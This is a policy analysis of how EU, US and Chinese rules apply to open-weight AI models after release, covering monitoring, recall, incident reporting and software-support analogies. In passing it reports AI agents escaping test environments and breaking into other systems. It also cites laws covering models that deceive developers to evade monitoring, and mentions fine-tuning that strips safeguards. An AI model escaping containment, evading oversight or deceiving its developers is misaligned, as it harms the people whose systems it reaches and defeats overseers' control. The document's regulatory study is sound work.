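The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover changes to a model after release. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), changes by the original developer are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. A developer that publishes repaired weights is therefore still responsible for the model it first released.

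Someone else who modifies the model rarely becomes a provider, because the modification must take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 4 × 10²⁴. A hobbyist who trains an adapter in 15 minutes on one graphics card would fall short by a factor of many millions. The European Commission says a modifier who exceeds the limit only has to document the changes and the new training data.

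This spares small developers from duties they could not realistically meet. But computing power measures how much effort went into a modification, not how dangerous it is, and fine-tuning that uses little computing power can remove a model's safeguards. Whoever removes them will usually have none of these duties, so the original developer has to consider that possibility in its own risk assessment. The Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of risk, and its definition of a model's use includes use by other people.

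### What companies promise when they sign the Code

Article 55 has no timetable and says little about methods. A company can sign and follow the Code to show that it complies, although the Code warns that this isn't conclusive evidence. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say that such a company should tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how it intends to meet them.

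Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable events would change that conclusion. After release, the company keeps testing the model, monitors it and takes account of serious incidents.

If the company later finds the risks unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, Measure 4.2 commits it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again before continuing.

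Under Commitment 6 of the Code, signatories protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. Ending this protection at release is sensible, since anyone can then download the weights. The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights, so a strong open-weight release can free other companies from the commitment to guard their weaker closed models.

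### Monitoring weights that strangers run

Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model's abilities and effects after release. It lists eleven example methods. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method. Here is how well each would work for copies that strangers run:

| Example method | Does it work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
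| Bug bounties | Yes | Anyone can test a copy and claim the reward |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Yes | Outsiders can run the tests themselves |
| Support for scientific research | Yes | Researchers can examine the weights directly |
| Dialogue with affected groups | Yes | Victims and defenders can describe harm without knowing who ran the model |
| Feedback from end users | Partly | The developer hears only from users who choose to write |
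| Anonymous reporting channels | Partly | Somebody must notice a problem and report it |
| Incident reporting forms | Partly | The person reporting may not know which model was involved |
| Watching code repositories, malware, forums and social media | Partly | Private use leaves no public trace |
| Collecting information on breaches of use restrictions | Partly | Breaches on private computers stay hidden, and some licences restrict nothing |
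| Logging and analysing inputs and outputs | Mostly no | The developer has no logs, though a durable watermark could identify some text |
| Monitoring features that outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | No | The developer can't see what happens on other people's computers |

Nine of the eleven methods are at least partly useful, so a developer can't dismiss the whole measure as impossible for open weights. But the first three in the table mainly show what the model can do. To learn how people actually use it, the developer depends on public traces of that use and on people who volunteer information.

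A signatory that also builds the model into its own products or services must monitor it there, which could give some hint of how people are abusing downloaded copies.

Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. A company can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, but it can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. That exception suits findings about misuse capabilities better than findings about flaws.

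The Code's glossary defines post-market monitoring as ending when the model is no longer available on the market, which leaves a serious gap for open weights. The definition works for a hosted model, because people can't use it once the company has switched it off. But the developer of an open-weight model could take down its download page and argue that it no longer had to monitor the model, even if millions of people still had copies. This might encourage a developer to withdraw a model it should be watching closely. However, the binding duty in Article 55 covers risks from a model's *use*, so the developer shouldn't assume that withdrawing the model ends this duty too.

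### Reports, deadlines and records

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. The Code's examples include a serious incident, better testing methods, and changes in the model's abilities through further training, extra tools or more computing power. Signatories have a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds to complete the update, and five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed version. If a signatory is itself changing the model, for example by publishing repaired weights, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

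For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this in three cases:

1. The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report.
2. The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model is at least about as safe as one that the company has already assessed.

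The Code counts access to new tools as a change, so an open-weight developer can't use the first exception every time just because its published file never changes. Routine reports also stop once the company's newer models have overtaken the old one. But people may keep using an old model for years, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the AI Office would then depend on updates prompted by specific events.

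The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 of the Code turns this into deadlines:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

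The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The developer of an open-weight model usually can't look up what an attacker typed, but the Code asks only for information "to the best of their knowledge". The Code also treats an incident as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, including some to mitigate the related risks. If the developer had to eliminate the danger, an incident involving open weights might never be resolved.

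Signatories keep information about incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later (Measure 9.4). They keep technical documentation about the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release (Measure 10.1). These records could help investigators even after the developer has stopped offering the model.

### What could "recall" mean for a model?

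Article 3 of the Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI *systems*, meaning complete applications such as chatbots. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The Act doesn't define either term for models, but the current text of *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall "the model".

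If a court applied the Act's definition of a system recall to released weights, none of its three parts would fit well, because the developer cannot get copies back or switch them off.

But the definition covers measures *aiming* at these results, so a recall arguably doesn't have to succeed. A developer could attempt one by emailing registered downloaders, asking hosting companies to stop running the model, and giving hubs the file hashes to block. The FDA applies a similar standard of reasonable effort to medical device recalls.

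The Act's definition of a recall also covers only systems that a provider has made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A recall might therefore not extend to a hobbyist's copy.

The Commission has more power to stop new downloads. The Act's definition of making a model available on the market includes free supply, if it is part of a commercial activity, but covers only the EU market. A developer could comply by blocking European visitors and still offer the weights elsewhere, much as Defense Distributed turns away some visitors from New Jersey. A European could still get the model from a re-uploaded copy or by disguising their location.

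Article 93 is also directed at providers, and a hub or volunteer who hosts a copy of someone else's model usually isn't one. The Commission would probably have to rely on another law or voluntary cooperation to have those copies removed.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request under Article 93. The Commission can request measures to mitigate systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". On that wording, it could ask a company to withdraw a smaller open-source model too, although a court might expect strong reasons.

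Another part of Article 93 may be more useful for open weights. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can begin a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to take mitigation measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding. They could include publishing a safety advisory, releasing repaired weights or giving browser makers early warning. A developer can do all of these without controlling the copies.

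### An example: new tools after six months

Suppose a company that has signed the Code releases a systemic-risk model on 1 March 2027. Six months later, outsiders publish free software that connects it to tools for testing and debugging code. With these tools, the model can break into widely used hospital software, which it couldn't do before. The weights haven't changed. The dates below are invented, but the duties are real:

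| Date | What happens | What the developer must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer releases the model | Give the AI Office its Model Report | Code |
| 1 September | Outsiders publish the tools | Send the six-month report, unless an exception applies | Code |
| 3 September | The developer sees a demonstration on a forum | Assess and mitigate the new risk | Act |
| 3 September | The same demonstration undermines its safety case | Begin updating the Model Report | Code |
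| 1 October | After 20 business days of tests, the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Stop offering the model, add safeguards and reassess | Code |
| 8 October | The developer confirms the updated report | Give it to the AI Office by 15 October | Code |
| 20 October | Police say criminals used the model to break into a hospital's network | Report the incident without undue delay | Act |
| 25 October | Five days have passed | Submit the first incident report by this date | Code |

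The developer might have to stop offering the model before 1 October. If the demonstration on 3 September were convincing, the developer could reasonably foresee that the risk would soon be unacceptable, and Measure 4.2 would already apply. The 20 business days come from the Code's guidance on how long evaluators need for most tests.

The shortest deadlines apply only after someone has been harmed. The developer knows about the dangerous ability from 3 September but has no incident to report, so it might not give the AI Office the updated report until 15 October. The Code also has no express commitment to warn the hospitals or the maker of their software, who could use those six weeks to prepare, though a responsible developer would warn them anyway.

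The outsiders have none of the duties in the table because they didn't train the model at all, let alone with a third of the computing originally used to train it. If they sold the model and tools together as an application, the Act's separate rules for AI systems might apply to them.

Withdrawing the model on 1 October would leave the copies made over the previous seven months in circulation, and the new tools would work with any of them. None of the duties in the table would have applied to a model too small for the systemic-risk class, even one equally capable of attacking hospitals.

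### Intimate images and child abuse material

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to ban certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies regardless of the model's size. It takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

The ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers other systems if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to produce such material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards must prevent people from producing the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

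According to the regulation's recitals, corrective measures must be reasonable for the particular system, and open-source release is one factor to consider. A provider might therefore have to publish a repaired version and stop offering the old one, but it would be hard to argue that the provider must retrieve every copy.

What counts as a "significant technical modification" is less clear. Training a small adapter hardly seems significant, but if the ban held the original provider responsible for every such adapter, few providers of open image generators could comply. The ban also covers AI systems, and weights on their own generally aren't a complete system, so it may be easier to apply to an image app built on an open-weight model than to the developer who published the weights.

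### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission. An open-weight model released in the summer of 2024 could therefore be public for three years before these duties apply to its developer.

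The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models. The channel for these companies could help the office learn about flaws in open weights, since they may notice a problem before the developer does.

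The most prominent case so far concerns models that companies were testing internally. In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that the AI Office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

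The Commission later asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to check what companies say about themselves.

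Formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

No publicly reported EU enforcement case appears to concern an open-weight release. OpenAI has published open weights, but the questions about its escaped agents are not about those weights. The AI Office may still have contacted open-weight developers privately. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, and a group that large would probably include some that publish weights. However, the article dates the requests to 1 September, which conflicts with Mätzler's account.

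The Commission could more easily show that the Act applies to an open-weight release than to an incident during internal testing. The Act exempts research, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts have questioned whether it covers such incidents. But a company that offers its weights for download in Europe as part of its business has clearly placed a model on the market.

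## Could software support rules serve as a model?

Like developers of open-weight models, software makers release products with faults they haven't found yet, and copies stay in use for years. EU law now requires software makers to handle security faults for a stated period, after which they may stop. Most of this scheme would work for flaws in open-weight models. But it depends on users wanting the fix, so it would do little about capabilities that some users want to misuse.

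### What a manufacturer owes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, even indirectly. A calculator program that never goes online still counts if it runs on a connected computer. The CRA applies to products that a business supplies in the EU, whether or not it charges for them.

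The manufacturer must set a support period, during which it handles the product's security vulnerabilities. The period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless they will use it for less time than that. The regulation's example of a shorter period is a contact-tracing app for a pandemic, while operating systems usually need more than five years. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

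Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. A fix from the last month of a five-year period would therefore stay online for almost ten years after support ended.

A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats every copy of a version of downloadable software as reaching the market on the day the manufacturer first offers that version. The support period starts that day, even for users who download the software later. If a program came out in January 2028 with five years of support, someone who downloaded it in December 2032 would get about a month of support.

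Manufacturers can sometimes handle a vulnerability without patching it. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that doesn't state the Commission's official position, say the response should match the risk. If strangers can take over a smart-home hub through the internet, the manufacturer may have to issue a patch immediately. If an attacker would have to dismantle an office printer and solder wires to it, a note in the documentation and advice to users may be enough.

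Manufacturers must normally provide security updates free, with an advisory, and separately from new features where technically feasible. They also need a policy for coordinated disclosure and a contact point that isn't just a chatbot. Many users don't install updates, as the Log4j downloads showed, but manufacturers are not responsible for that under the CRA. According to the FAQs, recalls are expected only in exceptional cases, mainly for hardware with a serious vulnerability that the manufacturer can't fix.

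Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. According to the law firm CMS's *AI in every product*, fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Reports within 24 hours

The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. They also cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into its updates.

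For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that the 24 hours start once an initial assessment has made the manufacturer reasonably certain. When ENISA's reporting website opened, it had no field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need their own records to prove that they reported in time.

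These deadlines are shorter than those in the AI Act's voluntary code, which allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But the CRA doesn't require a report when a researcher finds a vulnerability in good faith. Even if the CRA covered the model in the earlier example, which forwards emails to a stranger, the developer wouldn't have to report the researcher's discovery until learning that a criminal had used the trick.

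### Open-source software stewards

Much of the software that businesses rely on has no manufacturer under the CRA, because the people who publish it don't make money from it. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has told maintainers that most volunteer-run projects are not manufacturers under the law.

For some of this software, the CRA creates the role of open-source software steward, which carries lighter duties. A steward is a company or other organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable, without placing it on the market itself. Individuals can't be stewards. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company that sells one version of a program and gives away a nearly identical "community" version is the manufacturer of the first and the steward of the second.

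Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) reproduces the main duty, which is to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy. The policy must encourage the software's developers to build it securely, handle vulnerabilities effectively and report them voluntarily. Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities. How much they have to report depends, according to the draft guidance, on the help they give:

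| What the steward provides | What it must report |
|---|---|
| Only non-technical help, such as branding, events or governance rules | Nothing |
| Servers and other infrastructure for the project | Severe incidents that affect the software's security |
| Engineers who work on the software | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |

Stewards don't have to set a support period. An authority can order a steward to correct a failure, but Article 64 exempts stewards from fines. The exemption makes sense because a foundation that risked a €15 million fine for helping a free project might stop helping.

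The Eclipse Foundation is probably a steward for many of its projects. If a project only used the foundation's servers, the foundation would have to report a break-in that endangered the software. If the foundation's engineers also worked on the code, it would have to report exploited vulnerabilities too. Outside volunteers would owe nothing in either case.

The Eclipse Foundation has spent considerable effort preparing for the law. A working group founded by Eclipse, whose members include Microsoft, Siemens and Bosch, published a white paper on the steward's role, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. *The Eclipse Foundation and the ORC Working Group launch ORC Learning Hub* (Loungou, 2026) announced free training for maintainers and stewards in June 2026. The foundation has also agreed with the Apache, Python and Rust foundations, among others, to write common specifications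 for secure development.

It is still unclear which organisations the role covers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the final guidance, adopted in July 2026, for not specifying whether organisations that give only incidental support are exempt.

### Are weights software?

Under the CRA, only "computer code" counts as software. According to the draft guidance, this can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Both consist of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program reads. On this interpretation, a bare weights file is data and falls outside the CRA.

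A broader reading is also arguable, because weights determine what an AI system does, as code does in an ordinary program. Developers usually publish weights with configuration files and sometimes with code. Some older file formats can also hold executable code, and CMS reports that researchers found around 100 models on a large hub that ran malicious code when someone loaded them. It would be strange, though, if the same model were a regulated product in one file format and not in another. The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail for a file that contains only numbers, but no court appears to have considered the question.

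The draft guidance left the relationship between the CRA and the AI Act to possible later guidance. The large hubs don't appear to have published a position either. Under the CRA's recitals, merely hosting a product on an open repository doesn't amount to supplying it on the market, so the hubs have less at stake.

If weights did count as software, an open-weight developer could have full duties, light ones or none. The draft guidance treats a free program as commercial if its publisher uses it to sell other services, as with a free VPN app that offers extra servers for a fee. A company that gives away weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers might fall under that rule. The company could argue that the free weights are more like a community version, which would make it a steward.

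But a steward's software must be open source, which under the CRA requires openly sharing the source code. Most developers of open weights don't publish their training code or data, and it isn't obvious what a model's source code is. If a court decided that sharing the weights didn't meet the source code requirement, a company that released them commercially would be a manufacturer, subject to a support period and possible fines.

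CMS concentrates on the finished product, where the law is clearer. A business that builds a model into its own product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer, whether it downloaded the model or pays for access. CMS also calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of a "substantial modification", and whoever makes such a modification can become the manufacturer. This seems too broad a view of fine-tuning, because a modification is substantial only if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. Training a model to write in a firm's house style may do neither.

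The CRA will therefore reach many open-weight models indirectly. From December 2027, a company that releases an email assistant will have to deal with vulnerabilities in all its components, including a model whose developer has disappeared. The FAQs suggest disabling the affected function, replacing the component or writing a patch. The company must also tell whoever maintains the component about the vulnerability and share any fix it develops. If regulators apply this reporting duty to models, developers of open weights would start to receive reports from the people best placed to notice flaws.

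Manufacturers must also take care when choosing components, for example by checking the support period and the history of security updates. A model with a stated support period is therefore easier to build into a product, which gives its developer a commercial reason to promise support even if the CRA doesn't require it.

### How support ends in practice

Commercial suppliers usually publish an end date years ahead. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 and offered extra security updates for a limited time to users who weren't ready to move. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has a long-term support edition every two years that gets five years of standard security updates, while the editions in between get nine months. A hospital can therefore choose the long-term edition while a hobbyist takes the newest one.

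Well-organised volunteer projects do much the same. The developers of the Python programming language support each new version for about five years and publish the dates in advance. They had planned to end support for Python 2.7 in 2015, but extended it to 2020 because so many people still depended on it.

Smaller projects often stop without notice, and users find out when nobody answers a bug report. The Apache Software Foundation handles this better by moving retired projects to its "Attic", where the code stays available to read and copy, with a notice that the project has ended. The CRA similarly lets manufacturers keep public archives of old versions if they clearly warn users about the risks of unsupported software.

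Someone else can also revive an abandoned program. Apache ended support for version 1 of Log4j in 2015, but many companies kept using it. After the Log4Shell scare, Log4j's original author released a repaired copy of the old version under the name Reload4j.

Handing a project to a stranger is riskier. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package with more than a million downloads a week, gave control to a volunteer because he had lost interest in it. The volunteer added a component that contained code for stealing bitcoin. A similar handover could be worse for a model, because programmers can read suspicious code, but nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by reading billions of weights.

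Under the CRA, a manufacturer that is closing down must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand, but nobody has to find a successor. The recitals suggest that manufacturers consider giving the source code to another company, or to the public, when support ends.

### A support plan for one model

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model in March 2028 and voluntarily adapts the CRA's scheme to it. The plan might look like this, with invented dates:

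| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Publishes the weights, their hashes, a contact address and a support period ending in March 2033, and names a university institute as steward in case the company closes |
| Every September and March | Tests the model again with the latest tools and fine-tuning methods, and publishes a summary |
| 10 May 2029 | Learns that criminals are hijacking email assistants built on the model |
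| 11 May 2029 | Sends an early warning, followed by a fuller notification by 13 May |
| 7 June 2029 | Publishes repaired weights and a safety advisory, and sends a final report by 21 June |
| 1 March 2032 | Gives a year's notice that support will end |
| 1 March 2033 | Ends support and moves the model to a labelled archive |
| 7 June 2039 | May take down the repaired weights, ten years after publishing them |

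People can keep using a model for years after competitors overtake it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had millions of monthly downloads three years after its release, and a business that has tested all its prompts on one model has good reason to keep it. The company might still object that five years is too long for a model that will be overtaken in months. In that case, it could promise two or three years and extend the period if many people still used the model, as Python's developers did.

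Repeated testing could become expensive. If the company released six models a year and supported each for five years, it would eventually have 30 models to test. Testing each one twice a year at $50,000 a round (an invented price) would cost $3 million a year. A large developer could easily afford this, but a university laboratory couldn't, so it might test only after someone reported a problem, or rely on outside researchers.

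One CRA rule would reduce the number of versions a developer has to repair. A manufacturer that releases a substantially modified version can fix only the newest one if users of older versions can switch for free and don't have to pay to change their hardware or software. Applied to models, the rule would prevent a developer from abandoning users who can't run the replacement. OpenAI, for example, couldn't stop repairing gpt-oss-20b and tell its users to move to gpt-oss-120b, which needs five times as much memory. It is less clear whether the cost of rechecking prompts would also count.

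The end-of-support notice needs some adaptation, because the CRA calls for products with a user interface to tell people when support has ended, and a weights file has no interface. The developer could put the date in the configuration file that accompanies the weights, and programs that load models could display a warning after that date. This would work offline, without reporting anything to the developer. It would also work for derivatives whose makers copied the date, though many makers don't even copy the licence terms.

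If the company closed, the steward would need the tests, the data and code for making repairs, the records of past incidents and control of the download page, as well as the weights, which everyone already has. The published hashes would let users check that the steward hadn't changed the original files. Tests for misuse capabilities could help attackers, so the company should hand these over under a confidentiality agreement, as the CRA's recitals suggest for source code. The company should also set aside money at release, since it may be unable to pay for tests if it is going bankrupt. This steward would do more than the CRA requires of stewards, who don't have to repair anything themselves.

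### Where the analogy breaks down

Under the CRA, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it "in a system without permission of the system owner". Someone who runs a model on their own computer to attack Firefox owns that system, and the model is doing what they want. The exploited vulnerability is in Firefox, so Mozilla would have to fix it, and the model's developer would have nothing to report. If lawmakers simply extended the CRA to weights, its rules would not cover misuse capabilities.

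Even for flaws, repairing weights is less predictable than patching software. A programmer can often fix a security hole by changing only a few lines of code, but training a model to resist hijacking may also change how it answers unrelated questions. The CRA calls for manufacturers to separate security updates from other changes so that users don't have to accept new features to stay safe. This separation will often be impossible for weights, so a careful business will want to test the new version before switching.

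Old software, like old model weights, keeps running after support ends. But much of the risk then falls on the people who run the software, because attackers find new security flaws that nobody fixes. Those users have a reason to move to a supported version, although an infected computer can also endanger others, as happened with WannaCry. A criminal who uses an old model to write attacks has no such reason to switch. An end-of-support date helps honest users plan, but it is a poor guide to how long a model remains dangerous if misused.

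The parts of the scheme that gather and spread information therefore survive better than the ones that depend on a patch:

| Part of the scheme | For a flaw | For a misuse capability |
|---|---|---|
| Support period | Users know how long they can expect repairs | The danger may outlast it |
| Contact point | Users and researchers can report problems | Victims and researchers can report harm |
| Safety advisory | Goes to people who run the model | Goes to potential victims, who can defend themselves |
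| Regular re-evaluation | Finds flaws before attackers do | Shows whether new tools have made the model more dangerous |
| Repaired weights | Protect whoever installs them | Attackers keep the old file |
| Duties on companies that build products | They must fix or replace the model | Attackers who run the model privately have no such duties |
| Named steward | Can continue tests and repairs | Can continue tests and warnings |

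The 24-hour report would need new triggers to cover misuse. A developer could report when it has credible evidence that someone has used its model to cause serious harm, or that new tools have given the model a dangerous ability. The second trigger could warn potential victims before the first attack. It would also have to cover discoveries by well-meaning researchers, which the CRA leaves to voluntary reporting. A dangerous ability is harder to confirm than a break-in, so 24 hours may be too short for anything beyond a private early warning.

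## What do American and Chinese rules and voluntary frameworks ask for?

American state laws, Chinese guidance and voluntary frameworks mostly ask developers to report serious incidents, review their own safety plans and tell people about risks. A developer can do all of this without controlling the copies of its model. But the American state laws cover only very large models and mostly don't require a report until someone has been hurt. The most detailed advice on weights that nobody can recall is voluntary.

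### California's shutdown requirement

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to switch off any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

A developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training. Open-source developers objected that they could never do this for released weights, so the final text required a developer to stop only the models and derivatives it controlled. A developer could comply by switching off its own servers, even if every downloaded copy kept running. This made the duty possible to meet, but it also let a developer escape most of it by publishing the weights.

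Other parts of the bill covered copies outside the developer's control. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, thresholds almost no hobbyist could reach. The developer also had to review its safety procedures every year and report incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. An event could count as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

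Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. This concern is reasonable for open weights, because training gpt-oss-120b took at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the earlier estimate, one-thirteenth of the bill's threshold.

### Incident reports in California and New York

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no shutdown requirement, but it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The law makes no exception for open models.

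California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company protects its unreleased weights, so this duty ends at release, as it does under the EU's voluntary code. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the company's own framework. If a company promises in its framework to retest released models every six months, that promise becomes enforceable, so lawyers might advise the company to promise less.

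All developers above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
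- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test, the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first kind hardly fits an open-weight model, because the licence authorises everyone to download and alter it. The third is also an awkward fit, since the developer gave up control on purpose. The fourth assumes that the developer can monitor the model, which it can't do on someone else's computer. Harm from a catastrophic risk fits best, because the developer could learn about it from the police or the news.

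SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack on a hospital would probably not meet this definition if a criminal directed an open-weight model through each step. The EU's code could require a report of the same attack within five days.

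New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Even developers of open-weight models can meet this deadline, since they only have to report what they know. Neither this deadline nor SB 53's gives developers much reason to investigate, because both start only after a developer has discovered or confirmed an incident.

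### Federal policy

The US federal government has mostly encouraged open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised monitoring open weights for risks instead of restricting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for more open models, partly so that American ones could become a global standard. Neither document put duties on developers after release.

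The administration has also opposed state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for a proposal to Congress that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

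The main federal advice on misuse is NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which reached a second draft in January 2025. It covers both hosted and open-weight models, and one of its seven objectives is to collect information about misuse after release and respond to it. A developer can respond by limiting a user's access to a hosted model, but not to a downloaded copy. For open weights, the guide's advice on measuring risk before release is more useful. The guide also notes that developers have few options once the weights are widely available.

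American rules also have limited influence over foreign developers. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* links the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models to the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. The U.S. government can still test foreign open weights itself, as CAISI did with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and doesn't need the developer's permission.

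### What China asks of open-source developers

In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. China introduced new AI export controls that autumn, but Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight".

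The most relevant official guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 prepared it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator and released it on 14 September 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The framework recognises that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust their safety rules.

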